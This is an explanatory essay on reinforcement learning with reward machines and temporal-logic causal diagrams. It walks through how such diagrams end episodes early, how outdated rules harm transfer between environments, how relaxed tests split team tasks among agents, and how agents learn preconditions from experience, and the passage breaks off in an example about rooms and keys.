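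A well-known objection to simple regularity theories is that they wrongly classify two effects of a common cause as cause and effect. For example, going through the one-way door both traps the agent and gives it access to the key, so taking the key is a reliable sign that the agent is trapped but doesn't cause it to be trapped.

TL-CDs have one advantage over merely observed regularities. A diagram that holds is true of every sequence the agent could produce under any policy, not only of those past agents produced, so it supports some conclusions about interventions on the agent's own actions. The farmer can infer that planting the seed now would produce a tree, even if no farmer has ever planted one. The diagram does not support conclusions about changes to the doors, the keys or the market for trees, which are the changes that matter in transfer. The crossroad diagram does not even support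 conclusions about interventions on the agent's actions, because one of its rules describes the agent's habit of crossing only when the light is on, and a different policy would break that rule.

Daniel Neider and Zhe Xu, two of the researchers who introduced TL-CDs, have since worked with a more modest notion of causality. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026), they and their colleagues call a temporal pattern causal if it changes the environment's dynamics. In their main example, a patient's symptoms tend to get worse until the agent has visited certain gene sites in the right order, and tend to improve afterwards. They describe this usage as narrower than that of causal reinforcement learning in general, and state that they do not mean an interventionist model in the sense of Judea Pearl, who developed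 structural causal models. Taking key 2 would not count as causal under their definition, because it makes no difference to what happens next.

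## Building causal knowledge into a reward machine

Paliwal and colleagues run the causal automaton alongside the task and let it interrupt the agent. The 2024 method of Corazza and colleagues instead merges the automaton with the task's reward machine before training. It computes a reward machine B from the task's reward machine A, which may be probabilistic, and a causal automaton C for the building. B has the same optimal policies as A in that building, but it ends an episode once, according to C, the agent can no longer gain or lose reward. The agent then trains on B with ordinary QRM.

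### Combining the task with the rules

For the two rules about the soda and the flower pot, Corazza and colleagues draw one automaton each, with four and three states. If we combine them and merge the states that behave alike, only three remain, because after soda or the pot both rules together amount to "no office from now on":

- *Open*: the agent has touched neither the soda nor the pot.
- *Shut*: the agent has touched one of them, so it can no longer reach the office.
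- *Dead*: the agent has reached the office anyway, which breaks a rule.

Each state of the new machine is a pair $(u, c)$ of a task state and a causal state. On a label $\ell$, the task part moves with the same probabilities as before, and the causal part moves to $\delta(c, \ell)$. The payment changes only if the causal part ends up in the dead state:

$$\sigma_B\big((u,c),\ell,(u',c')\big) = \begin{cases} \sigma(u,\ell,u') & \text{if } c' \text{ is not dead} \\ m & \text{if } c' \text{ is dead} \end{cases}$$

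Here $m$ is the same negative number for all such moves. The task has five states, so the product has 15. On the sequence {coffee}, ∅, {office}, the causal part stays open and the machine gives a reward of 1 or 0.1 as before. On {soda}, ∅, {office}, the machine goes from $(q_0, \text{open})$ to $(q_3, \text{shut})$, stays there for a step, and then moves to $(q_4, \text{dead})$, where it gives a reward of $m$ instead of 1. If the rules hold, no agent can produce this sequence, so no agent ever receives $m$, and the penalty only affects a calculation done before training.

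### Choosing the penalty

The calculation is *value iteration*, a standard procedure that applies the following equation over and over until the numbers settle:

$$v^*(u) = \max_{\ell} \sum_{u'} \tau(u,\ell,u')\,\big[\sigma(u,\ell,u') + \gamma\, v^*(u')\big]$$

The maximum is over all labels, so $v^*(u)$ is the expected return from $u$ for an agent that could make any event happen at will. Corazza and colleagues set the penalty to

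$$m = -1 - \max_r |r| - \max_u v^*(u)$$

where the maxima are over the payments and states of the original machine. The largest payment for coffee or soda is 1. The largest value is also 1, because an agent in $q_1$ or $q_3$ needs only one label with the office in it. This gives $m = -3$.

Any negative number would work here, because an agent with soda can wait forever for a return of 0, which is higher. Corazza and colleagues' drawing of part of the product for this example shows −1 where the formula gives −3, and their 2025 paper on teams of agents uses −1 for all tasks that give a reward of 1 on completion.

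In other tasks, the formula can give a penalty that is too mild. Suppose a machine gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent completes the task, the discount factor is 0.95, and a rule forbids completion. Obeying the rule gives a total return of −20, but the penalty $m$ is only −2, so breaking the rule looks better in the calculation. This does not harm the final policy, because adding an imaginary option can only widen the range of returns that look possible. A badly chosen $m$ may therefore cause the calculation to miss a dead end, but not to report one that doesn't exist.

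### The best and the worst that can still happen

The method runs value iteration twice. The first run uses the product itself and finds the best return that the rules allow from each state. The second uses a copy that reverses the sign of every reward from the original machine but keeps the penalty of $m$ for moves into the dead state. Reversing the sign of the second result gives the worst return that the rules allow.

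For the office, ignoring discounting, the values are as follows:

| Task state | Causal state | Best return in the original machine | Best return under the rules | Worst return under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q_0$, no drink | Open | 1 | 0.91 | 0 |
| $q_1$, good coffee | Open | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $q_2$, bad coffee | Open | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| $q_3$, soda | Shut | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $q_0$, no drink | Shut | 1 | 0 | 0 |
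| $q_1$, good coffee | Shut | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $q_2$, bad coffee | Shut | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

In the original machine, soda is worth 1 and coffee 0.91, so fetching soda looks better. Under the rules, an agent with soda can only wait, for a reward of 0, or attempt an impossible delivery, for a reward of −3. Soda is therefore worth 0, and the value of the starting state falls from 1 to 0.91.

Every state whose best and worst returns are both 0 becomes a terminal state of B. An agent that steps onto the soda cell now gets a reward of 0 and starts a new episode, instead of wandering until it hits the pot or runs out of time. The same happens if it enters the soda room with coffee, because the causal part shuts regardless of what the agent is carrying. Only three of the 15 states, the open ones at the top of the table, remain non-terminal.

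The calculation with reversed signs matters when a task includes penalties. Suppose the machine also subtracts 0.5 for breaking a vase. An agent with soda can gain no more reward, but it can still lose 0.5. The worst return is therefore −0.5, so the episode continues and the agent can still learn to walk around the vase. If the method used only the best return, it would end the episode too early.

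This test also avoids two faults of the earlier algorithm, QTLCD. Given the rule that an agent with coffee eventually reaches the office, QTLCD gave the reward at the coffee machine. In the product, waiting never leads to the dead state, so the best return with coffee is 1, the worst is 0, and the agent goes on to learn the way to the office. QTLCD also rewarded a future success as if it had already happened, which ignores discounting. The method of Corazza and colleagues never gives the reward early. For the farmer who has just planted the seed, the best and worst returns are both 1, but the episode continues until the tree grows. One could avoid that wait by giving the known value as the reward immediately, since value iteration already discounts it correctly.

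### Why the optimal policy stays the same

Corazza and colleagues prove that if the diagram holds for the environment, QRM with machine B converges to an optimal policy for the original task as training continues indefinitely. This does not imply that the agent learns faster, and the evidence for that is experimental. The proof divides the construction into three changes and shows that each preserves the optimal policy or lets one recover it.

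One change is to track the causal state without altering the rewards. This gives the agent extra memory that it doesn't need. The building's next state depends only on the current cell and the action, and the task's next state depends only on its current state and the label. The optimal value $q^*(s,u,c,a)$ is therefore the same for every causal state $c$ that can occur with $s$ and $u$. The proof substitutes the original machine's optimal values into the equations for the larger machine and checks that they solve them. To turn a policy for the product into one for the original machine, one picks, for each $s$ and $u$, any causal state that the agent has encountered with them.

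Another change is to set the reward for each move into the dead state to $m$. If the diagram is correct, these moves have probability 0 from every state the agent can reach, so they drop out of the equations for those states, and any number could replace $m$.

The last change is to end episodes in states where both returns are 0. Write $B_1$ for the product and $B_2$ for the copy with reversed signs. For every policy $\pi$ and every cell $s$,

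$$0 = -v^*_{B_2}(u) \;\le\; v_\pi(s,u) \;\le\; v^*_{B_1}(u) = 0$$

where $u$ now stands for a state of the product. All policies earn exactly 0 from there on, so it makes no difference what the agent does or whether it continues.

The theorem requires the diagram to hold in the strict sense, but the proof uses only the fact that the causal automaton never enters its dead state, so the method applies more widely than the theorem states. For example, the rule that a tree follows a planted seed does not hold in the strict sense, but in the year of planting the automaton is only waiting for the tree. If every planted seed grows, the automaton never enters the dead state and the proof still holds.

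### Four case studies

Corazza and colleagues compared their method with QRM on the original machine in four small grid worlds and averaged the rewards over 20 runs.

| Task | Grid | What can go wrong by chance | Rules in the diagram | Training steps plotted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring coffee or soda to the office | 5 × 5 | The coffee is bad 10% of the time | No office between soda and pot; no office after the pot | 20,000 |
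| Open doors A and B in any order | 3 × 3 | Opening a door fails 10% of the time | No door B after door A, whose cell traps the agent | 40,000 |
| Open doors A, B, C and D in any order | 6 × 6 | Opening B fails 10% of the time, and the agent ends up at D | No A, B or C after door D, whose cell traps the agent | 80,000 |
| Take key 1 to exit 1 or key 2 to exit 2 | 17 × 9 | Leaving by exit 1 fails 10% of the time | No exit 1 after door b; no exit 2 after key 2; key 2 four steps after door c | 40,000 |

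The agent with the diagram learned faster in all four tasks. Corazza and colleagues say it needed significantly fewer steps but don't say by what factor. The curves are also hard to convert into success rates. They show reward per step on an axis that runs to 100 for the coffee task, although the machine never gives a reward above 1, so the plots must use a scale the paper doesn't explain.

The two-door task shows that a diagram can contain much of the solution. The agent has to open door B first, because door A traps it. The diagram's only rule is that B never follows A, so the episode ends as soon as the agent steps onto door A first. After a few such failures, only the correct order is left to try. If the agent opens B first and then fails to open A, the episode continues, because it can try A again.

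All four environments contain a trap, and each diagram shows it. This setup favours the causal rules, because a QRM agent without them spends the rest of the episode in the trap. A stronger comparison would include a simple remedy that needs no causal knowledge, such as starting a new episode whenever the agent has been in the same cell for ten steps. In the two tasks with trapping doors, this would probably achieve much of the same gain. It would help less with the soda, because the agent can walk around the room before it touches the pot.

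The small office has a similar structure to the coffee task. Its one-way doors make the route through key 2 and exit 2 impossible, although that route appears to earn 1 for certain, while exit 1 earns 1 only 90% of the time. Once the agent goes through door b, the task machine can only proceed with key 2, and the rules forbid exit 2 after key 2. The best and worst returns therefore fall to 0, and the episode ends at door b.

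One rule in this diagram is doubtful. It requires the agent to have key 2 exactly four steps after going through door c, as it would if it walked straight to the key. An agent that steps back on the way arrives late, which sends the causal automaton to its dead state. The diagram then does not hold, and the theorem does not apply. The mistake probably had no effect on the results, since an agent that comes through door b never gets as far as door c.

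### Rules that add nothing

Merging the automata makes the machine larger, which might slow learning. To test this, Corazza and colleagues repeated the experiments with an additional automaton that had no dead state and therefore ruled nothing out. It made the machine five times larger, but the agent learned as fast as before. The researchers conclude that useless or redundant knowledge does not reduce the method's performance.

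With QRM, this result was almost certain in advance. Suppose the extra automaton has five states, so that every state of the machine has five copies. The copies have the same rewards and transitions, and QRM updates the tables of all of them after every step. If the tables start out equal, they stay equal, apart from chance differences where the machine's transitions are random. The agent therefore behaves as it would with one copy. Each step does take more computing time and memory, which a plot of reward against steps does not show. Ordinary Q-learning over the pairs would need more steps to learn, because it updates only the copy that the agent is in.

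Corazza and colleagues introduce the test by hypothesising that their algorithm is robust to mistakes, imprecision and even malicious input. The test supports a narrower conclusion about redundant rules, which allow everything that can happen. The experiments include only one false rule, meaning one that forbids something that can happen. That rule, about door c in the small office, is there by accident and probably never applied, so the experiments do not show how well the method works with false knowledge.

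### Moving the task to another building

In their abstract, Corazza and colleagues describe the method as "aiding the transfer of task specifications to new environments". The same phrase appears in the abstract of an earlier version, *Expediting Reinforcement Learning by Incorporating Temporal Causal Information*.

The argument for this approach is that it keeps the task separate from the facts about the building. To reuse the coffee-or-soda machine from an open-plan building in the one with the one-way door, a designer leaves the machine unchanged, writes the two rules about soda and the pot as a diagram, and computes the product. A third building needs only new rules. Ten tasks and ten buildings therefore require ten machines and ten diagrams instead of a hundred machines edited by hand. In the 2025 paper, Corazza and colleagues add that manual changes to a reward machine can have unintended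 consequences and lead to a different optimal policy. The automatic construction avoids this as long as the diagram is correct.

The product can also show that a task is impossible before the agent takes a step. If the target building had no coffee machine, its diagram would include the rule G ¬coffee. Both drinks and the starting state would then have a value of 0. A positive value does not prove that the task is possible, because the rules may allow sequences that cannot occur in the building.

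However, no experiment moves a task from a source environment to a target. Each compares learning with and without a diagram inside one environment, as does the 2025 paper. The small office comes closest to a change of setting, but it combines a layout like that of Paliwal and colleagues with a different reward machine. Transfer would instead keep the task and change the environment.

I think the experiments that Corazza and colleagues ran also cover transfer for a developer who already has a correct diagram of the target. A reward machine contains no learned values, so an agent that receives one from another building is in the same position as an agent whose developer has just written it. Training that agent in the target with the correct diagram is then the same as those experiments. But the experiments don't cover the work that makes transfer different from starting afresh, which is finding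 out which old rules still apply, writing the new ones and checking them.

A direct test of transfer would start with a reward machine and a causal diagram for one building, change the doors, and compare four agents: one with no diagram, one with the old diagram, one with a corrected diagram, and one with a hand-edited reward machine. The published experiments include only agents with no diagram and agents with a diagram written for their current building.

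### The cost of an outdated diagram

Suppose the building managers replace the one-way door with an ordinary one and remove the flower pot. The agent can now carry soda to the office for a guaranteed reward of 1. If the developer keeps the old diagram, $(q_3, \text{shut})$ is still terminal in the product, so every episode in which the agent picks up soda ends on the soda cell with a reward of 0. The agent learns to fetch coffee instead and earns 0.91 on average.

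The loss of 0.09 is small only because the coffee machine is good. If it produces bad coffee with probability $f$, and the task machine contains the correct value of $f$, coffee is worth $1 - 0.9f$:

| Target building, with soda now deliverable | Best possible return | Return with the old diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee is bad 10% of the time | 1 | 0.91 |
| Coffee is bad 50% of the time | 1 | 0.55 |
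| No coffee machine | 1 | 0 |

In the last case, the agent never earns any reward, although the task is easy. Longer training does not help, because no episode continues past the soda cell. The developer sees only zero rewards, just as in a building where delivery is impossible.

The convergence theorem does not rule this out, because the old diagram doesn't hold in the new building. The proof assumes that an agent with soda earns 0 whatever it does, but such an agent can now earn 1.

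A false rule can also cause a successful delivery to be penalized. Suppose the lift in the source building did not stop at the office floor, so the diagram includes the rule that an agent that enters the lift does not reach the office before it takes the stairs. In the target, the lift goes all the way up. Entering the lift does not end the episode, because the rules still allow a delivery by the stairs. But if the agent rides up with good coffee and walks into the office, the causal automaton enters its dead state and the machine gives a reward of −3 instead of 1. The agent therefore learns to take the stairs or, if they are closed, to stay away from the office, since never arriving gives a reward of 0.

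Missing rules are much less harmful than wrong ones. An agent with no rules that moves from the open-plan building to the one with the trap wastes time on soda but eventually learns to fetch coffee. Deleting a rule from a correct diagram always leaves a correct diagram, so a developer who is unsure whether a rule still holds in the new environment should delete it and accept slower learning.

### Noticing that a rule is false

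*Advice-Guided Reinforcement Learning in a non-Markovian Environment* (Neider, Gaglione and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that can recover from mistaken advice. The agent has to infer the reward machine from experience, and the user gives advice as automata that describe which label sequences might earn a positive reward. If the agent earns a positive reward on a sequence that one of these automata excludes, the algorithm discards that automaton and infers the smallest reward machine that fits the remaining advice and the recorded counterexamples.

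In a task with four steps in a fixed order, the median training time fell from 454,500 training steps without advice to 142,500 with complete advice. Neider and colleagues report that the algorithm quickly eliminated incorrect advice and still found an optimal policy. They also prove that the algorithm converges to an optimal policy if the episodes are long enough.

Their advice is about rewards and a TL-CD is about the building, but the same principle could apply to both. A single delivery of soda is enough to refute the rule that soda never reaches the office. As with QTLCD, though, the agent would have to continue some episodes after the outcome seems settled. If it continues one in 20, and an exploring agent with soda reaches the office in one in 20 of those, refuting the false rule would take about 400 trips to the soda cell on average. In the lift example, the agent would not have to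 continue episodes in this way to produce the evidence, since a reward of −3 can occur only if a rule is false. A developer who checks the training record for that number would find the mistake.

A map of the target building makes it possible to check the rules before training. Searching all combinations of a cell and a causal state shows whether the agent can ever drive the automaton into its dead state. The five-by-five grid has at most 75 combinations. The search requires a list of possible moves but not their probabilities.

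False rules would be less dangerous if the diagram were used for reward shaping, which Corazza and colleagues suggest as another use for the values from the product. Suppose each state's potential is the best return under the rules, episodes run to their natural end, and the machine keeps its original rewards. The potential is 0.91 at the start and 0 once the agent has soda, so the agent immediately loses 0.91 when it picks up soda. This discourages the trip but doesn't rule it out. If the agent delivers the soda, its total is 1 − 0.91 = 0.09, while coffee averages 0.91 − 0.91 = 0. Soda is still the better choice because potential shaping preserves the optimal policy whether or not the rules behind the potential are true. The drawback is that an agent in a real trap stays there until the episode ends.

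### The size of the machine and the work of writing rules

The product has one state for each pair of task-machine and causal-automaton states, and both machines can grow quickly. A task machine that records which doors are open needs $2^n$ states for $n$ doors, which is 16 for the four-door task and more than a million for 20 doors. If a building has ten one-way doors, each of which cuts the agent off from a different room, the causal automaton has to record which of them the agent has used. That takes 1,024 states plus the dead state, so the five-state machine for the coffee task would grow to 5,125 states. The published construction also lists the machine's response to every possible label, and the number of labels doubles with each new event.

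Some of this growth is avoidable, because the published algorithm creates every pair and keeps them all. In the office, only three of the 15 states are both reachable and non-terminal, fewer than the four non-terminal states of the original machine. In the four-door task, the rule about door D lets the agent stop as soon as it has used D with another door still closed. Removing unreachable states and merging all terminal ones would often produce a smaller machine than the original.

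People write the diagrams by hand. Someone has to notice that the pot blocks the way from the soda to the office and express this correctly in temporal logic. A description of typical behaviour can easily be mistaken for a constraint, as the rule about door c in the small office shows. Anyone with a complete map could compute the rules, but could often compute a good policy directly as well, so hand-written diagrams are most useful to people who know a few important facts about a building but not its full layout. Corazza and colleagues later worked on inferring temporal causes from experience to reduce this dependence on experts.

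Machine B's terminal states and penalties encode facts about one building, and B doesn't mark which parts came from the task and which from the rules. Someone who receives only B therefore cannot easily remove an outdated rule. For transfer, the developer should pass on the original machine and the diagram as separate files and compute a new product in each building.

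## When two specifications are equivalent in one environment only

Merging the rules about soda and the flower pot into the coffee-or-soda machine produces a second machine that gives the same rewards in that building. The two machines differ in an open-plan building, where an agent can deliver soda and only the original machine gives a reward for it. Two specifications are *equivalent relative to an environment* if they give the same rewards on every label sequence attainable there, even if they differ on other sequences.

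Two specifications that are equivalent in one environment remain equivalent in the target environment if it makes no new sequences possible. Closing a door therefore preserves their equivalence, though it may make the task impossible. They may no longer be equivalent after a door is opened, even though the agent has more ways to complete the task.

An agent cannot use its experience to distinguish two reward machines that are equivalent in its environment. Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, present an algorithm that infers a reward machine from the rewards an agent receives. They prove that, with long enough episodes, the algorithm eventually finds a machine that agrees with the true one on all attainable sequences. In their test with a simulated car that must obey right-of-way rules, the inferred machine differed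 from the true one but was equivalent to it on the given road map.

Such a reward machine is risky to transfer. Suppose an agent infers the coffee-or-soda task in the building with the trap, and the coffee machine there is reliable. The agent never sees anyone deliver a soda, so its data fit both a reward machine that rewards soda delivery and one that does not. The algorithm favors smaller reward machines, but these two have the same number of states. Whether the agent fetches soda in an open-plan building would depend on an arbitrary choice between them.

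With a map of the target, a developer can check whether two machines are still equivalent. Xu and colleagues prove that if two machines disagree on any attainable sequence, they disagree on one with at most $2^{|M|}(|A_1| + |A_2| + 2) - 1$ labels, where $|M|$ is the number of environment states and $|A_1|$ and $|A_2|$ are the sizes of the machines. For 25 cells and two machines with five states each, this bound is about 400 million labels. A direct search that tracks the cell and both machine states together needs much less computation. These have only 25 × 5 × 5 = 625 combinations, so the search finds any disagreement within 625 steps.

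A causal diagram can be used when no map of the environment is available. If the diagram is true of the environment, it allows every sequence that can occur there, so two reward machines that agree on every sequence it allows must be equivalent in that environment. Corazza and colleagues use this idea in their 2025 paper to divide a task among several agents.

### Splitting a team's task

One could treat a team as a single agent that controls all the bodies, but the number of joint states grows exponentially with team size. In *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Neary, Xu and colleagues (2020) estimate that a table for three agents on a ten-by-ten grid would need about two billion values. They instead derive a smaller reward machine for each agent from the team's machine and train the agents separately.

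The machines here read one event at a time, stay where they are if they have no edge for an event, and give a reward of 1 when the task is complete. Each agent has a *local event set*, the events it can sense. Its *projected reward machine* comes from the team's machine in three steps:

1. Merge any two states joined by an event that the agent cannot sense.
2. If two merged states have edges for the same sensed event, merge the states those edges lead to, and repeat until nothing changes.
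3. Count a merged state as complete if it contains a complete state of the team's machine.

Merging discards information, so the local machines together may no longer specify the team's task. To check this, Neary and colleagues form the *parallel composition* of the local machines, which runs them side by side, simultaneously updates all machines that share an event, and gives a reward once every machine is complete. The strict test requires this composition to be *bisimilar* to the team's machine, meaning their states can be paired so that the initial states form a pair, the task is complete in both states of a pair or in neither, and every event leads from one pair to another. For deterministic machines like these, bisimilarity guarantees that the composition and the team's machine reward exactly the same event sequences.

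### Door, generator, pipe

The generator task of Corazza and colleagues fails this test. Two agents must start a generator during a flood. Agent 1 closes a leaking pipe and unlocks a door, and agent 2 goes through the door and starts the generator. If the generator starts before the pipe is closed, the team's machine enters an unsafe state from which it never gives a reward. Agent 1 senses the pipe and the door, while agent 2 senses the door and the generator but not the pipe.

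For agent 2, the projection merges "door open, pipe leaking" with "door open, pipe closed". Starting the generator leads to the unsafe state if the pipe is leaking and to success if it is closed, so the second step merges the unsafe state with success. The resulting three-state machine rewards agent 2 for starting the generator after the door opens. Agent 1's machine rewards closing the pipe and opening the door in either order.

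| Order of events | Agent 1's machine | Agent 2's machine | Team's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe, door, generator | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Door, pipe, generator | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Door, generator, pipe | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The composition has six reachable states, the same number as the team's machine, and differs from it by one edge. Once the generator is running in the flood, closing the pipe completes both local tasks, but the team has already failed.

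This order cannot happen in the grid, because a one-way ramp between the pipe and the door stops agent 1 from returning to the pipe once it has unlocked the door. If agent 1 learns from its local machine, it will close the pipe first, since no other order earns it any reward. The split works in this grid although it fails the strict test.

### The relaxed test

Corazza and colleagues express the effect of the ramp as the rule G(door → G ¬X pipe), which means that nobody closes the pipe after the door opens. Its causal automaton $\mathsf{C}$ has three states: one before the door opens, one after, and a dead state for a pipe closed too late. The relaxed test composes both sides with this automaton before comparing them:

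$$\mathcal{R} \parallel \mathsf{C} \;\cong\; (\mathcal{R}_1 \parallel \dots \parallel \mathcal{R}_N) \parallel \mathsf{C}$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the team's machine, $\mathcal{R}_1, \dots, \mathcal{R}_N$ are the local machines, and $\cong$ means "is bisimilar to". A composed machine gives a reward only if the automaton $\mathsf{C}$ also accepts. When the events occur in the order door, generator, pipe, $\mathsf{C}$ is in its dead state, so neither side gives a reward. The two sides had disagreed only in this way, so the generator task passes.

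The theorem states that if a split passes the relaxed test, then for every attainable sequence the team's machine gives a reward of 1 exactly when all the local machines do. For the proof, note that if the diagram holds, $\mathsf{C}$ accepts every attainable sequence, so composing with it changes no reward on those sequences. Passing the test then means that the two sides agree. A second theorem shows that any split that passes the strict test also passes the relaxed one, whatever the diagram.

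Corazza and colleagues also require the diagram to hold for the environment. Without this condition, any split of any task could pass the test, because a diagram that forbids every sequence removes all rewards from both sides. More generally, adding a rule to the diagram can turn a failed test into a pass but never the reverse, so a developer who wants to split a task may be tempted to add rules.

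Splits that pass also come with bounds on the team's chance of success $V$. Let $V_i$ be the probability that agent $i$'s local machine reaches completion when the whole team acts together. Then

$$\max\{0,\; V_1 + \dots + V_N - (N-1)\} \;\le\; V \;\le\; \min\{V_1, \dots, V_N\}$$

If two agents succeed 95% and 90% of the time, the team succeeds between 85% and 90% of the time. The lower bound weakens quickly in larger teams and is 0 for ten agents that each succeed 90% of the time.

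The success rates from separate training cannot simply replace the $V_i$, because an agent that trains alone gets simulated signals for the events it shares with teammates. In the generator task, agent 2 has a 0.3 probability at each training step of being told that the door has opened, so during training the door always opens eventually. If the real agent 1 never unlocks it, $V_2$ is 0 however well agent 2 did alone.

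### The generator, laboratory and buttons studies

Corazza and colleagues compare training agents separately with using a centralized Q-learning controller, and test each approach with and without a causal diagram. The diagram also lets agents end episodes early when they can no longer succeed, as in the single-agent method.

| Task | Agents | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 2 | 50 | Separate training converged in about a tenth of the steps |
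| Laboratory | 2 | 50 | Separate training with the diagram needed far fewer steps than the centralized controller |
| Buttons | 3 | 10 (2 for the centralized controller) | The centralized controller did not converge within a million steps |

In the laboratory task, a conveyor belt takes both agents to an accident, which is equally likely to be a fire or a radioactive spill. Only agent 1 can sense fire, and only agent 2 can sense radiation. The agents must meet at the right tool for the accident. Their local machines agree with the team's machine because the two accidents never happen together. If both could happen, the sequence belt, fire, radiation, fire tool would produce a reward of 1 from the team's machine, while agent 2's machine would still require the radiation tool.

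The buttons task comes from Neary and colleagues, who split it without any causal knowledge. One agent presses a yellow button so that a second can reach a green one. Pressing the green button lets a third agent join the second at a red button, which takes two agents to press. Pressing the red button clears the first agent's way to the goal. The 2025 version adds one-way doors and a diagram that identifies the region from which an agent can no longer reach the red button or the goal.

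These studies are good evidence that training agents separately saves time. They provide less evidence about the relaxed test, because the test does not alter the local machines. A developer who ignored a failed strict test would train the agents on the same machines and get the same policies. The relaxed test adds a reason to trust the result. That matters most when the building changes, and none of the studies tested such a change.

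### When the ramp becomes two-way

Suppose we replace the ramp with a level floor. Agent 1 starts three steps from the door and five steps from the pipe, in opposite directions. To do both tasks, it now needs 5 + 8 = 13 steps if it closes the pipe first and 3 + 8 = 11 if it unlocks the door first. Trained alone on its local machine with discounting, it learns to unlock the door first. Agent 2 waits at the door and needs five steps from there to reach the generator.

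When the two agents act together, the door opens at step 3, the generator starts at step 8 and agent 1 closes the pipe at step 11. Both local machines give a reward of 1, and the team's machine gives 0. If every step goes as intended, $V_1$ and $V_2$ are both 1, so the bounds would imply that the team's probability of success is exactly 1, but it is actually 0.

The specifications are unchanged. The team's machine still expresses what its author wanted, and the team can still satisfy it by closing the pipe first. Only the split no longer matches the task, because it relied on the ramp to prevent an order of events that the local machines accept.

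The laboratory split can fail in the opposite way. If a fire and a spill occur together in a new laboratory, agent 1 goes to the fire tool and agent 2 to the radiation tool. Each tool requires both agents, so they wait for each other indefinitely, although the team's machine would have accepted one of the tools.

Rerunning the relaxed test with a diagram of the target would reveal the change in the ramp before any training. The rule about the door and the pipe no longer holds, so the developer removes it. With no rules left, the automaton accepts everything, the relaxed test becomes the strict one, and the split fails. The comparison is fast for a small team because its running time is proportional to the number of events times the total number of states on both sides, or 3 × (18 + 36) = 162 with the old automaton included. However, composition multiplies the sizes of the local machines,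 so ten agents with four states each produce about a million states.

A developer could also have the comparison list the sequences on which the two specifications differ. In the generator task, all of them have the pipe closed after the door opens. The developer then only has to determine whether agent 1 can get from the door to the pipe in the new building.

### What a wrong diagram hides

The relaxed test takes only automata as input, so if it is given the old diagram, it passes in the new building as it did in the old one. Training the agents separately doesn't reveal the problem either, because both earn their full reward.

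An outdated diagram can also prevent the failure. If agent 1 trains with the old rule, its episode ends with a reward of 0 whenever it unlocks the door first, so it keeps closing the pipe first. The team then succeeds but takes two extra steps. The failure can occur when the developer corrects the diagram used for training but not the one used for the test. This mistake is realistic because the method accepts separate diagrams for training and testing, and Corazza and colleagues use different ones in the laboratory task.

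Running the whole team against the original team machine reveals the error. If the agents synchronise correctly on shared events, and all the local machines reach completion in a run where the team's machine does not, then a rule in the diagram is false. This check requires a record of all the events, which a developer has in simulation but may lack if the task was split because of privacy or poor communication. A missing rule is less serious because, although it can make the test reject a split that would have worked, it cannot make the test accept one that fails.

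### Splits that do not depend on the ramp

A split that passes the strict test rewards the right sequences in every building, whatever the doors and ramps allow. When a split fails, Neary and colleagues suggest adding events to the local event sets, which requires more communication. If agent 2 can also sense the pipe, its local machine is the same as the team's machine and gives no reward for starting the generator in a flood.

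*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) presents a newer method that avoids choosing event sets by trial and error. It treats each occurrence of an event as a separate event, identified by the state of the team's task in which it happens. In the paper's example, a team of chess pieces has to press a yellow plate twice. The knight presses it first and the rook second, and the rook does not need to know about the first press. The paper proves that if the team can still finish its task from every state, separating events this way always makes it possible to construct three-state local automata that recombine into the team's task. The unsafe state of the generator task would have to be removed to meet this condition. In three benchmarks with five runs each, the trained teams succeeded every time, and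 comparable methods needed about 7 to 11 times as much training time.

Even a split that is correct in every building may be impossible to carry out in some of them. *Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams* (Shah, Lauffer and colleagues, 2025) describes three robots, two of which have to meet at headquarters before the team repairs two stations. The grid contains a hazardous zone that admits only one robot at a time, and the robots do not know about it in advance. Several splits pass the strict test, but the zone and the distances determine which ones the robots can complete and how quickly. The guarantees of Neary and colleagues do not cover this case because they assume that agents do not get in each other's way. Shah and colleagues generate a set of valid splits and let the team try them during training, choosing those that have worked well more often while still testing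 the others. In a new building, the same splits remain valid, but the team has to find out again which one works best.

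## Learning the causal rules from experience

People write the causal diagrams that Corazza and colleagues add to reward machines, but when a task moves to a new building, often nobody has described that building yet. The agent can then try to learn the causal rules itself by trying actions and seeing which fail, watching for signs that the dynamics have changed, or testing candidate causes in simulation.

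### Preconditions and effects

Xu and Fekri describe the environment on two levels. On the lower level, a robot moves its wheels or joints. On the upper level, it takes actions such as "go from room X to room Y", and the state is a list of facts, such as "the robot is in room 1" or "a red lock separates rooms 1 and 4". Each upper-level action has *preconditions*, the facts that must hold for it to work, and *effects*, the facts it adds or removes.

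The robot first learns to carry out the individual actions. It then picks high-level actions at random and records the facts before and after each one. From these records it learns the rules in two steps:

1. It groups the records by action and by what changed. Two records go together if their changes match after renaming the objects, so a move from room 1 to room 2 counts as the same kind of change as a move from room 5 to room 6. Attempts that changed nothing form a group of failures.
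2. For each kind of change, it looks for a logical condition that separates the successes from the failures. This is *inductive logic programming*, which derives rules from positive and negative examples. Xu and Fekri do it with a small neural network whose nodes behave like "and" and "or", so that they can read the trained network as a rule.

For a set of rooms with coloured keys and locks, the robot learned three rules about going from X to Y:

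- If a corridor connects X and Y, the robot ends up in Y.
- If X also contains a key, the robot takes the key along.
- If a lock separates X and Y and the robot has a key of the same colour, the robot ends up in Y and the way stays open.

A person still has to supply the vocabulary, which is the list of possible facts, before learning starts. The robot could learn that the red key matters because "The robot has a red key" was on the list, but it could not learn that a door opens only during office hours if the list included no facts about the time.

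### An instruction that leaves out the key

In one of their examples, a user asks the robot to visit rooms 3, 2, 1 and 4 in that order:

$$\mathbf{F}\big(\text{room}_3 \wedge \mathbf{F}(\text{room}_2 \wedge \mathbf{F}(\text{room}_1 \wedge \mathbf{F}\,\text{room}_4))\big)$$

A lock separates room 1 from room 4, and the key is in room 8, which the instruction doesn't mention.

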